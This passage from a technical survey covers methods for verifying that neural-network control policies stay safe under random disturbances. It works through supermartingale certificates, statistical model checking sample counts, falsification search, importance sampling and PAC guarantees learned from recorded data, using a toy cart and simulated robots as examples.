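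For the cart, B(x) = x² works if the target is the region within 0.6 meters of the middle. Its average decrease in one step is 0.75x² − 0.25, which is at least 0.02 outside the target. If the target were the region within 0.5 meters, B would fail because x² rises on average at the target's edge. B is at most 1 on X_0 = [−1, 1] and at least 4 off the track, so 1/(1 − p) = 4 and p = 75%, while the true probability is above 99%. The bound on the expected time from x_0 = 1 is even looser, at 50 steps, when the cart typically takes about two.

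### The learner and the verifier

Writing down a suitable supermartingale by hand is impractical for a pendulum controlled by a neural network. Žikelić and colleagues instead alternate between a learner that trains a candidate and a verifier that tries to prove it correct.

The policy is first trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then trains a second network to represent B. The loss is a sum of penalties, one for each condition, which are positive only where the candidate violates the condition. For the condition on the average, the learner uses the mean of B over sampled next states. This estimate is accurate enough for training but can't prove that the condition holds, so the verifier uses guaranteed bounds instead.

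If the verifier finds points where a condition fails, it passes them to the learner, which adds them to the training set and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the conditions hold or when time runs out. The learner can keep the policy fixed and train only the certificate, or it can train both networks together.

The verifier's first difficulty is the average over w, for which a neural network has no simple formula. It divides the disturbance set W into cells W_1, …, W_m and uses

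$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Pr(w \in W_i)\,\sup_{w \in W_i} B(f(x,\pi(x),w))$$

Interval arithmetic bounds each supremum by passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer.

We take the cart at x = 1 with B = x². Very large pushes would make the supremum infinite in the outermost cells, so we cap B at 4, the highest value the proof needs. Žikelić and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the state space is closed and bounded. The exact average is 0.50, while the bound is 0.88 with cells half a meter wide and 0.53 with cells 5 centimeters wide. Lechner and colleagues compared their bounds with sample means at 100 random states of a pendulum and found the bounds tight even with a modest number of cells.

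### From grid points to every state

The verifier can compute these bounds at only finitely many states, but the decrease must hold at every state. It therefore checks a stricter condition at grid points and uses Lipschitz constants to show that the decrease also holds between them.

Choose the grid so that every state x is within a distance τ of some grid point y, where distance is the sum of the differences in each coordinate. Let L_f, L_π and L_B be Lipschitz constants of the transition function, policy and certificate. Moving from y to x changes the action by at most L_π τ, so under the same disturbance the next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The value of B there changes by at most L_B times as much. B at the present state also changes, by at most L_B τ. If every relevant grid point satisfies

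$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(f(y,\pi(y),w))\big] < B(y) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_B\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big)$$

then B decreases on average at every state in between as well. For the conditions on X_0 and X_u, interval bounds on B over each grid cell are enough.

The formula for K is conservative, even for the cart. With L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, it bounds the distance between the next positions of two nearby carts by 1.5 times their current distance. The true factor is 0.5, because the policy's action offsets part of the difference. On the track, x² has Lipschitz constant 4, so K = 4 · 2.5 = 10. The smallest decrease outside the target is 0.02, so τ must be below 2 millimeters, and covering the rest of the track takes about 700 grid points. The actual grid must be finer, because errors in the bound on the average use up part of the 0.02 margin. With four coordinates and the same spacing, the grid would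 have about 240 billion points. Lechner and colleagues name this exponential growth with dimension as the main limitation of their method.

The verifier computes a Lipschitz constant for a neural network by multiplying bounds for each layer. The product can be far too high, so the learner's loss includes a penalty on it. The penalty favors smoother policies and certificates, which the verifier can check on a coarser grid.

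### The early experiments

Lechner and colleagues tested their stability method on two tasks, each with two state variables. One was a linear system whose actions the simulator clipped to a fixed range. The other was an inverted pendulum, which the policy must balance upright while noise disturbs its angle and speed. The absolute values of the state variables could add up to at most 0.5, and the target region was the set of states where they add up to at most 0.2. The programs found a valid certificate for the linear system in 559 seconds and for the pendulum in 176 seconds.

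Žikelić and colleagues used noisy versions of the same two systems and a third task, in which an agent must reach a target without hitting either of two obstacles. They compared their certificates with a simpler approach that first trains a ranking supermartingale and only afterwards works out what its values imply about safety. These were the highest reach-avoid probabilities that each approach proved:

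| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

A second experiment is more informative about verifying a policy that someone else has trained. The researchers stopped the initial training after 20 rounds instead of 100 and kept the resulting policies fixed. The programs found no certificate for any of the three. When the learner could also adjust the policy, the programs proved bounds of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. These proofs apply only to the adjusted policies. The failures don't show that the original policies were unsafe, because a search can also fail when the network is a poor fit or the grid is too coarse.

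### Logarithms for high probabilities

A success rate of 93% is too low for most machines, but a higher probability requires a steeper certificate. B must rise from at most 1 on X_0 to at least 1/(1 − p) on X_u, and 1/(1 − p) is a million when p = 99.9999%. These sets are one meter apart for the cart, so B must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 999,999, which requires a correspondingly fine grid.

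Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the logarithm of B instead. Their function, here called ℓ, is at most 0 on X_0 and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on X_u. For p = 99.9999% this is only 13.8. Outside the target, wherever ℓ is below that level, it must satisfy

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp \ell(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \le \ell(x) - \varepsilon$$

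The exponential of ℓ is then an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the guarantee is the same.

The verifier can use a coarser grid when it works with ℓ instead of exp(ℓ). If ℓ changes by at most τK between a grid point and its neighbors, exp(ℓ) changes by a factor of at most e^(τK), so the verifier can allow for the same relative error everywhere. A direct check of exp(ℓ) would use one absolute error for the whole state space, set by the steepest part of exp(ℓ), near X_u. In a numerical example with p = 99.99%, the researchers' condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

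They also compute better Lipschitz constants. Their example is a small network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

$$\max(0,\,4a - b) + 2\max(0,\,b - a)$$

The usual method multiplies the largest total effect of one input on the neurons, 4 + 1 = 5, by the largest output weight, 2, to get 10. But the first neuron has half the output weight of the second, so its changes should count half. The largest total effect is then 4/2 + 1 = 3, and the product is 6. The bound can be tightened further because max(0, z) is the average of z and |z|. For the linear half, the verifier can combine the layers before taking bounds, so effects of opposite sign cancel. This gives 4, the exact constant for this network.

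The next table compares the complete method with the researchers' own implementation of the earlier method, at levels from 80% to 99.9999%. They ran each case ten times with a 30-minute limit and counted it as solved if at least eight runs succeeded.

| Task | Highest level, earlier method | Time for 99.9999%, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 175 s |
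| Inverted pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 137 s |

Logarithms alone were enough for 99.9999% on three of these four tasks. The harder layout also needed the better Lipschitz constants.

All four tasks have only two state variables. On two tasks with three, the new method reached 99.9999% on one and 99.99% on the other. In a preliminary test with four, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. Here too the learner adjusts the policy during the search. The programs worked with policies from four other training algorithms in most cases, but no single choice of settings worked for every task. The 99.9999% figure also assumes that f and the noise distribution are exactly right, but the uncertainty in most measured distributions is much larger than one in a million.

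### Requirements about the whole future

Some requirements are more complicated than reaching a target safely. A patrol robot might have to keep revisiting two rooms forever and never enter a third. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. A standard translation adds a small memory to the state and turns the requirement into a list of pairs of sets (A, G). For each pair, a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit G infinitely often.

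A certificate for one pair resembles a ranking supermartingale. On average, it falls by at least ε in states in A but not in G and doesn't rise in states outside both, but it can rise in G. A run can't keep visiting A without eventually returning to G, because the certificate has a lower bound and can't keep falling.

Until recently, such certificates could fail to prove requirements that were true. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and wins or loses 1 dollar on each coin toss. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent and slightly unfavorable while in debt. With probability 1, the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. If the chance of winning in debt is 45%, someone who owes 1 dollar gets back to zero with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each spell of debt therefore has at least an 18% chance of being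 permanent, so the gambler can't keep escaping debt forever.

Earlier certificates with real-number values can't prove this. They imply a finite expected time to reach debt, such as the bound B(x_0)/ε, but with a fair coin the gambler's expected time to reach debt is infinite. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues divide the proof into parts that don't need a finite expected time. They first find a region that the system stays inside with high probability. For each pair, they then find a set J inside that region such that, from any state in J, the probability of ever visiting A again is at most some constant less than 1. In the casino example, J is the set of debt states. The last step is to prove that runs staying in the region keep returning to G or J.

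This method is provably complete on countably infinite state spaces. If a requirement holds with probability 1, certificates exist that prove it. If it holds with probability p, then for any q < p, certificates can prove that it holds with probability at least q. The division into parts also works for continuous states, but a complete rule for the last part is missing there. The result doesn't provide an algorithm for finding the certificates. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the reach-avoid property.

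### Value functions as certificates

Training a certificate network after the policy may duplicate work, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate the policy's value function V^π. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, from May 2026, Abate and colleagues prove that with a suitable reward

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V^\pi(x)$$

is a certificate.

The simplest case is a requirement to visit a set G infinitely often. The reward is 1 at each step spent in G and 0 elsewhere. No return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so B is never negative. Outside G the immediate reward is 0, and the value of a state is γ times the average value of the next one. Therefore

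$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(x_{t+1})] - V^\pi(x_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(x_{t+1})]$$

The right-hand side is positive if the policy reaches G, so V^π rises on average and B falls. If the expected time to reach G is at most h steps from every state, B falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), which is the ε in the definition.

For a general pair (A, G), the reward must also be 1 in states from which the system will never visit A or G again. Identifying these states is usually unrealistic. A second design avoids this by rewarding visits to G, penalizing visits to A outside G, and discounting only at the states it rewards or penalizes. Its reward depends only on the requirement, but the unusual discounting may make the value function harder to learn.

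The theorem assumes a policy that meets the requirement with probability 1 and reaches the rewarded states within a bounded expected time. A user needn't verify these assumptions, because any function that satisfies the certificate's conditions is valid. One can therefore estimate V^π, form B and check it directly. The conditions require an invariant set that contains the starting states, which the user has to find separately. The theorem doesn't give a bound such as 99% for a policy that sometimes fails.

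The experiments used a 20-by-20 grid world, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, they tested one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and another that doesn't. Solving linear equations gave the exact value functions. Every certificate for a satisfying policy passed the check, and every certificate for the other policies failed. A probabilistic model checker confirmed which policies satisfied their requirements.

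The researchers leave continuous states to future work. A neural network would have to approximate V^π there, and the margin for error could be very small. With γ = 0.99 and an expected 500 steps to the target, the guaranteed decrease is about 0.00007 per step, for a function that can reach 100.

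## Testing a policy on sampled disturbance sequences

Every method so far requires analyzing f. Worst-case programs enclose its output in boxes, and computing certificates requires its average over w. For the walking robot, f is a physics simulator that computes contact between the feet and the floor, and deriving useful bounds from its code is impractical. But a verifier can still run the simulator, so it can draw a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, simulate the closed loop, record whether the trajectory enters X_u, and repeat.

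Computer scientists call this kind of testing statistical model checking. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, 2011) describes it as a trade-off between testing and formal verification. It takes far less memory and time than exhaustive methods, but its answer is never certain. It treats the system as a black box, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2021) defines as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about. The survey counts neural networks with millions of weights as black boxes, even if the weights are available.

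### How many runs are enough

Let p be the probability that the policy fails in a randomly drawn scenario. The probability that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. If p is above ε, this is less than (1 − ε)^N. The verifier therefore picks N so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

and approves the policy only if all N runs pass. A policy that fails more often than ε then has at most a probability δ of being approved, which is the (ε, δ) guarantee. With ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives 458.2, so 459 runs are enough.

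*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Tempo and Dabbene, 1997) brought explicit sample counts of this kind into control engineering. *Monte Carlo Methods for Process Algebra* (Grosu and Smolka, 2005) presents the formula as a hypothesis test for finite-state programs, in which N runs without a failure reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least ε.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of state variables. It is 459 for both the cart and a robot with 18 state variables, whereas the neural certificates struggled with four. Esposito, Leva and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Design of Industry-Size Control Systems With Formal Quality Guarantees*, used statistical checks to design controls for an industrial model with 1,276 equations, 152 continuous state variables and 38 discrete ones in a few hours on an ordinary workstation. Only the runs have to be independent,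 so the disturbances within a run can depend on each other in any way. For example, gusts that persist from one step to the next need no special treatment if the simulator generates them.

Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra runs than verifying a smaller failure rate. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a million raises the number of runs required from 459 to 1,375. Lowering ε to one in a million, with δ at 1%, raises it to about 4.6 million. In the earlier example with uniform pushes of up to 1.05 meters, the cart left the track in 1 run out of 7.6 million. Confirming a rate that low would take at least 35 million runs.

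The same number of runs also works for quantities other than pass or fail. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, state the result for the worst sampled value of any performance measure. Suppose we run the cart 459 times and the farthest it gets from the middle is 1.9 meters. Then, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of future runs will go farther, even though we didn't choose the 1.9 meters in advance.

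### Good policies often fail the check

With normally distributed pushes of standard deviation 0.5 meters, the cart's policy fails in about 0.44% of ten-step runs from the middle, well below ε = 1%. But the probability of 459 runs without a failure is 0.9956^459, or about 13%, so the check rejects this acceptable policy about seven times out of eight. A policy needs a failure rate of about 0.15% to have an even chance of passing, and about 0.023% to have a 90% chance.

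A verifier can reduce these false alarms by permitting some failures in a larger sample. If the check permits m failures, N must be large enough that a policy with failure rate ε has at most a probability δ of failing m times or fewer. The binomial distribution gives these counts for ε = δ = 1%:

| Failures permitted | Runs needed | Chance that the cart's policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 13% |
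| 1 | 662 | 21% |
| 5 | 1,307 | 49% |
| 10 | 2,010 | 72% |
| 20 | 3,304 | 93% |

The verifier has to fix the limit m before the first run, because raising it whenever a failure occurs amounts to running several tests and reporting only the one that passed.

It would also be a mistake to read δ as the probability that an approved policy is bad. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 policies, of which 95 fail in just over 1% of runs and five are as good as the cart's. With 459 runs each, it should expect to approve 0.94 of the bad ones and 0.66 of the good ones. More than half of the approved policies would then be bad, even though the check approves any given bad policy less than 1% of the time. (These are only barely bad. A policy that fails in 2% of runs gets through about once in 10,000 tests.)

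Estimating the failure rate takes many more runs than checking that it is below a limit. For the cart's failure rate of 0.44%, reducing the standard error to a tenth of that rate takes about 22,600 runs. Esposito and Picchiami (2022), in *Estimation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*, estimated how far a pumping system's water level strays from its target on average. Getting within 5% of the true value, with 95% confidence, took about 19,300 simulations and nearly two hours on 16 parallel workers. Getting within 0.5%, with 99.5% confidence, took about 584,000 simulations and 57 hours.

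Because the runs are independent, they can be split across computers, and the speedup is almost proportional to the number of computers. Melatti (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describes a study of household electricity demand that needed about a billion samples. The computation would have taken about a month on one machine, but took under two hours with 89 parallel workers.

### Training until the check passes

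*SMC-ES*, the method of Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, tests the policy on sampled disturbance sequences as part of training. The closed loop includes an environment model, which consists of an initial distribution and a random process that generates the disturbances. The verifier draws scenarios from this model. The policy passes a scenario if it violates no safety constraint at any step up to the horizon and its total reward is at least a threshold γ.

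The algorithm starts with a small set of scenarios and alternates between two phases:

1. A solver searches for a policy that is safe on every scenario in the set and has the highest possible minimum reward on them.
2. The verifier draws new scenarios at random and tests the policy on them, with ε = δ = 1%. If every run passes, the algorithm returns the policy and its reward threshold. Otherwise it adds failing scenarios to the set and goes back to the solver.

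The solver doesn't need derivatives of the simulator. It shifts the network's weights slightly in a random direction and, separately, by the same amount in the opposite direction, then runs both versions and compares their scores. After many such comparisons, it moves the weights toward the versions that scored better. The score includes a penalty for safety violations, whose size adapts during training. To save time, the solver estimates each move using only the scenarios with the worst combinations of reward and violation. In the first round it averages over these scenarios, and after a failed check it switches to the worst of them.

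Curcio and colleagues first applied the verifier to 25 policies from a public collection, RL Baselines3 Zoo. Other people had trained these policies with seven common algorithms on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the walking task. The researchers checked only safety and set no reward threshold, and 6 of the 25 policies passed. Four of the six controlled the one-legged Hopper, and none of the four policies for the Humanoid passed. A rejected policy may still fail in fewer than 1% of runs, for the same reason that the cart's policy usually gets rejected. The researchers say that a policy needs well over 1,000 consecutive clean runs to pass. A robot that falls on average once in 1,000 runs would complete 1,000 runs without falling only 37% of the time.

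The paper's own method produced a policy that passed on each of the four robots. The table gives the verified reward thresholds next to the best average reward among the competing published methods listed in the paper.

| Robot | Verified threshold | Verified threshold with 1% noise | Best rival's average | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 | 16.6 |
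| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 | 8.7 |
| Walker2D | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 | 8.1 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 | 7.5 |

On Humanoid, the reward that nearly every run should exceed is higher than the best rival's average, which is a strong result. On Ant, that reward is more than a third lower than the best rival's average. The *SMC-ES* training times are for up to 1,000 processors in parallel. The Humanoid policy would have taken about 10,900 hours on one processor, while the rivals took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics card. The hardware is too different for an exact comparison, but *SMC-ES* clearly used much more computing, and some of its high scores may come from that rather than from the verification loop.

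In other tasks, the robots earn reward for speed but must never exceed a speed limit. The method again found policies that passed for all six robots. Most of the rival methods, which only try to keep average violations low, broke the limit on most of the robots. Unexpectedly, training with noise took more solver steps but fewer failed checks, probably because noisy runs already expose the policy to many different situations. For the speed-limited Humanoid, the threshold was slightly higher with noise (6,336) than without (6,288), so the noise-free search had evidently not found the best policy.

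### Paying for repeated attempts

The 1% confidence parameter applies to a single test, but *SMC-ES* keeps testing new candidates until one passes. If every candidate fails in just over 1% of runs and each test uses 459 runs, the probability of approving at least one is about 9.5% after ten tests and 63% after a hundred.

Curcio and colleagues don't correct for this. Their algorithm uses the same δ in every call to the verifier, and their proof of correctness covers only the last call. The theorem behind the verifier, taken from Esposito and colleagues, applies to one call on one fixed policy.

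Alamo and colleagues give a rule that does cover repeated attempts. Attempt k may use up only a share 6/(π²k²) of δ. These shares add up to 1 over all attempts, so the probability of ever approving a bad candidate is at most δ. If no failures are permitted, attempt k needs

$$N_k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\pi^2 k^2}{6\,\delta} \right\rceil$$

runs. With ε = δ = 1%, this is 511 for the first attempt, 971 for the tenth and 1,432 for the hundredth. The correction is cheap because the count grows only with the logarithm of k.

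The omission probably matters little for the published policies. A candidate that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.0043% probability of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. If every approval really requires at least 1,000 such runs, the total probability of a wrong approval stays below 1% for up to 231 attempts. The stated guarantee then holds because of the larger samples, even though the proof does not establish it.

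All this assumes new scenarios for each attempt. Scenarios can be reused if the list of candidates is finite and fixed in advance: n candidates can share one sample of N scenarios if n(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ. A million candidates need only 1,833 scenarios. But a network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has so many possible settings that the same formula requires about 22 million. Testing only the final policy on 459 new scenarios takes far less computation.

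If a design must pass every run to be approved, acceptable designs may never be approved, because the required number of runs grows with each attempt. Alamo and colleagues construct a problem in which up to 10% failures are acceptable and the best design fails about 7.4% of the time. With δ = 0.0001 and a slightly different division of it among attempts, their bound implies a probability above 98% that no design is approved in a million attempts. They address this by allowing more failures in later, larger samples.

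### What the certificate covers

Curcio and colleagues certify with 99% confidence that, in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the environment model, their Humanoid falls or earns a reward below the threshold within the horizon. This is weaker than their claim that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". Because the guarantee is an average over starting states, the robot could still fall every time from a few rare ones.

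A limit of 1% per run allows many falls. The walking task lasts eight seconds, so an hour contains 450 runs. A robot that fell in 1% of them would complete an hour without falling about once in 90 attempts. This calculation assumes that the robot restarts from its upright posture every eight seconds, since the certificate doesn't cover starts in mid-stride. A simulation has to stop at some point, and the model checker PRISM by default stops each sampled path after 10,000 steps and reports an error if the requirement is still undecided.

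The certificate also assumes that disturbances follow the simulator's distribution. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) notes that statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the distribution of the inputs. In the cart example, a small error in the spread of the pushes can raise the failure rate several times, so a policy that passes in the simulator can have a real failure probability far above ε. More simulations won't reveal the error, because they all use the wrong distribution.

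### Searching for a failure

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. On average, it takes about 230 ten-step runs to see the cart leave the track with normally distributed pushes, and about 7.6 million four-step runs in the example with uniform pushes. Engineers who want to find and fix a weakness can instead search for a failing scenario by choosing the disturbances themselves, which is called falsification.

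A search needs a measure of how close a safe run came to failing. For requirements written in temporal logic, the usual measure is *robustness*, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the requirement. Robustness is negative if the trajectory violates the requirement. For the cart, it is the smallest value of 2 − |x_t| over the run. An optimizer changes the disturbances to reduce robustness, and has found a failure once robustness drops below zero.

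Minimizing the smallest margin over a run can be difficult, as the cart shows. If it starts at x_0 = 1 and nothing pushes it, its positions are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the smallest margin is the 1 meter at the start. A weak push later in the run doesn't change that minimum, so it gives the optimizer no information about which way to push. If the optimizer minimizes the margin at the last step instead, every push to the right reduces it. Simple hill climbing then soon reaches the four full pushes that take the cart to 2.03 meters, the failure that random sampling finds once in 7.6 million runs.

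The margin can also be insensitive to some variables when the variables have different scales. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The requirement holds as long as either distance is large enough, so the margin is the larger of the amounts by which the two distances exceed their limits. If the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, these amounts are 4,500 and 200 feet, so the margin is 4,500 feet and small changes in altitude don't affect it. Rescaling the variables helps, but requires knowing their ranges.

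A falsifier may return a bizarre scenario, such as ten extreme gusts in alternating directions. It is often more useful to know the most likely way to fail:

$$\max_{x_0,\,w_0,\dots,w_{H-1}}\ p(x_0, w_0,\dots,w_{H-1}) \quad\text{such that the trajectory enters } X_u$$

where p is the probability density of the scenario. For the cart starting in the middle with normal pushes, we can solve this by hand. The density falls as the sum of the squared pushes rises, so we want the smallest sum that still takes the cart two meters. The solution is a series of pushes in the same direction, each twice as strong as the one before. The last four are about 0.19, 0.375, 0.75 and 1.5 meters, and they take the cart to 0.25, 0.5, 1 and finally 2 meters. The density of this sequence is about seven times that of a single two-meter push with no others. An engineer would learn from this that the cart typically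 fails after a build-up, and that a controller with a stronger response at one meter might prevent it.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find such failures. The policy under test stays fixed, and a second agent learns to choose the disturbances. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, this agent receives a reward of log p(w_t | x_t) at every step before a failure, and a penalty if the run ends without one. These rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so among sequences that cause a failure, more likely ones give a higher total reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent does best by never pushing the cart, since zero is the most likely push.

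Other searches limit what the disturbances may do. In driving simulations, for example, some researchers penalize other cars for breaking traffic laws, because a crash caused by someone driving the wrong way gives little information about the policy under test.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A search finds failures but not how often they occur. Importance sampling can estimate this with far fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The verifier draws disturbances from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by giving each failing run the weight p(w)/q(w). The average of these weights, with passing runs counting as zero, has the true failure probability as its expected value:

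$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\right] = \int \mathbf{1}\{\text{failure}\}\,p(w)\,dw = \Pr(\text{failure})$$

If the cart starts at x_0 = 1, a push above 1.5 meters takes it off the right end in one step. This has a probability of 0.135%, and estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 74,000 ordinary runs. If the pushes are drawn from a normal distribution centered at 1.5 instead of 0, with the same spread, half of the runs fail. A failing run with push w gets the weight exp(4.5 − 6w), which is 0.011 at w = 1.5 and smaller for stronger pushes. The same accuracy then takes about 340 runs.

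Sampling from q reduces the number of runs needed only if q covers all the ways to fail. Suppose the cart starts in the middle, so that pushes above 2 and below −2 both cause a failure, and the verifier centers q at 2. The sample will contain no failures on the left, because pushes below −2 are at least eight standard deviations from the center of q. The estimate will be half the true probability, and the spread of the weights will not reveal the error. The mistake is obvious for the cart because of its symmetry, but a verifier testing a robot with thousands of random numbers per run may not know how many separate ways of failing there are.

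### When a search finds nothing

A failing scenario refutes a worst-case claim, however the verifier found it. It doesn't necessarily refute a probabilistic claim, because the scenario could be extremely unlikely. A search that finds no failure proves neither claim, even after millions of runs.

The (ε, δ) guarantee depends on drawing scenarios at random from the distribution the claim is about. An optimizer chooses each scenario based on earlier results, so (1 − ε)^N is no longer the probability that a bad policy would escape detection. Suppose a software fault cuts the cart's brakes whenever a push is between 0.300 and 0.301 meters. This happens in about 0.66% of ten-step runs with normal pushes, so 459 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one such run. A search that moves toward stronger pushes may skip this narrow range and never test it.

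A worst-case conclusion requires covering every scenario. If there are finitely many, a verifier can simulate them all. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a method for generating them from a formal model of the disturbances. With four possible pushes at each of ten steps, the cart has about a million scenarios per starting state, few enough to simulate. The noisy walking robot has about 23,000 random numbers per run. Even if each could take only two values, the number of scenarios would have nearly 7,000 digits.

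When disturbances are continuous, any finite set of runs leaves some disturbance sequences untested. A Lipschitz constant can bound the outcomes of those sequences using the results of nearby tested ones, but a black-box simulator doesn't provide one. A constant estimated from sampled runs may be too low, because the samples can miss the steepest change just as they can miss a failure.

Falsification can still be combined with sampling. The failures it finds are good training scenarios, and they may include rare ones that the verifier in *SMC-ES* would almost never draw. The final check must use new random scenarios, and it needs a simulator that can produce as many as the formula requires. Recorded disturbances from a real machine are limited in number, and their distribution is unknown.

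## Inferring the disturbance from recorded data

The owner of a real cart usually doesn't know the distribution of the pushes or a firm limit on their strength, but may have a log of past runs. If f is known, the owner can compute each push from the logged positions and actions as w_t = x_{t+1} − x_t − u_t. The log may be unrepresentative, so any guarantee based on it holds only with confidence 1 − δ.

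If the verifier knows f, it needs the log only to infer the distribution of w. If it knows neither, it has only the recorded transitions from one state to the next. Sometimes the verifier has an estimate of the distribution that it trusts to within some distance. The guarantee must then hold for every distribution within that distance.

### The largest push on record

The most direct method turns the log into a bounded set and then applies worst-case verification. Let r be the size of the largest of N independent recorded pushes, and let q be the size that a push exceeds with probability ε. If r is at least q, a new push exceeds r with probability at most ε. r is smaller than q only if all N pushes are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. If this probability is at most δ, then with confidence 1 − δ the interval from −r to r contains a new push with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the same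 formula that gave the 459 test runs, applied here to single pushes.

The probability that any of ten pushes exceeds r is at most 10ε. To keep the probability of failure over ten steps below 1%, we therefore set ε = 0.001, which requires 4,603 recorded pushes for 99% confidence. The policy passes if the cart stays on the track under every sequence of ten pushes of size at most r.

With normal pushes of standard deviation 0.5 meters, about one in 4,600 exceeds 1.85 meters, so r is typically about that large. The cart can tolerate pushes of only about 1 meter. Two pushes of 1.85 meters take it from the middle to 1.85 and then 2.78 meters, so the method rejects a policy that keeps the cart on the track in more than 99.5% of ten-step runs. A longer log doesn't help, because more data can't lower the largest recorded push.

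The main problem is that the method requires the cart to survive ten very strong pushes in a row, when even one is rare. Eliminating sampling error wouldn't solve this, because 0.1% of pushes in the exact distribution exceed 1.65 meters, which is still too strong for the worst-case proof. If we shrink the interval to one meter, the proof succeeds, but the bound on the failure probability is then 37%, the share of ten-step runs that include a push of more than one meter.

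Applying the formula to whole runs is less wasteful. The same log contains 460 blocks of ten pushes, and since f is known, we can simulate the cart under each block. If none of these runs fails, the failure probability from the chosen start is at most 1%, again with 99% confidence. The farthest the cart gets in 460 such runs is typically about 2.2 meters, compared with 3.7 meters under repeated pushes of 1.85. Even 2.2 meters is slightly too far, so the policy usually fails this check too, as it did with simulated runs. Permitting 20 failures in 3,304 runs largely solved that problem in simulation, but here it would require a log of 33,040 pushes. The result also covers only one policy, one start (or initial distribution) and one horizon, whereas the interval works for any policy. Training the policy on the same log would invalidate the test.

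### Certificates that hold for every recorded disturbance

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, fit a certificate to the samples instead. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard name for guarantees with an ε and a δ.) They assume that f is known and continuous and that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution on a closed, bounded set. Their certificate h is positive on the region it certifies, unlike the barrier functions above, which are small there. It must satisfy two conditions for some γ between 0 and 1:

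- h(x) ≤ 0 outside the safe set.
- h(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ γ h(x) for every safe x and every w in W.

If h(x) is positive, so is h at the next state, and the states with positive h form a robust invariant set. The researchers then replace "every w in W" with "every recorded w". An optimizer chooses the m coefficients of h, usually a polynomial, to make h large on average over the safe set. Their theorem says that if the number of samples M satisfies

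$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\Big)$$

then, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the system stays in the certified region for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k, from every state in that region. The number of coefficients matters because a more flexible function can fit the accidents of a particular sample more closely. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 4,382 samples.

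The method found a certified region for seven of ten test systems, which had two to six state variables. A worst-case version of the same conditions did so for three. On the first system, the sampled certificate with ε = 0.01 covered 65% of the safe set and guaranteed five safe steps with probability 95%. The worst-case certificate covered 45%, but its guarantee has no time limit, and it took 4 seconds to compute, compared with 463 for the sampled certificate. This comparison favors sampling because the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.094, while the worst-case method must allow for values up to 0.6, more than six standard deviations away.

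The guarantees also weaken quickly over time. For seven of the systems the researchers used ε = 0.1, which guarantees only a 35% probability of ten safe steps. In their sequel on infinite-time safety, Wu and colleagues note that with ε = 0.03 the finite-time bound is close to zero beyond 100 steps.

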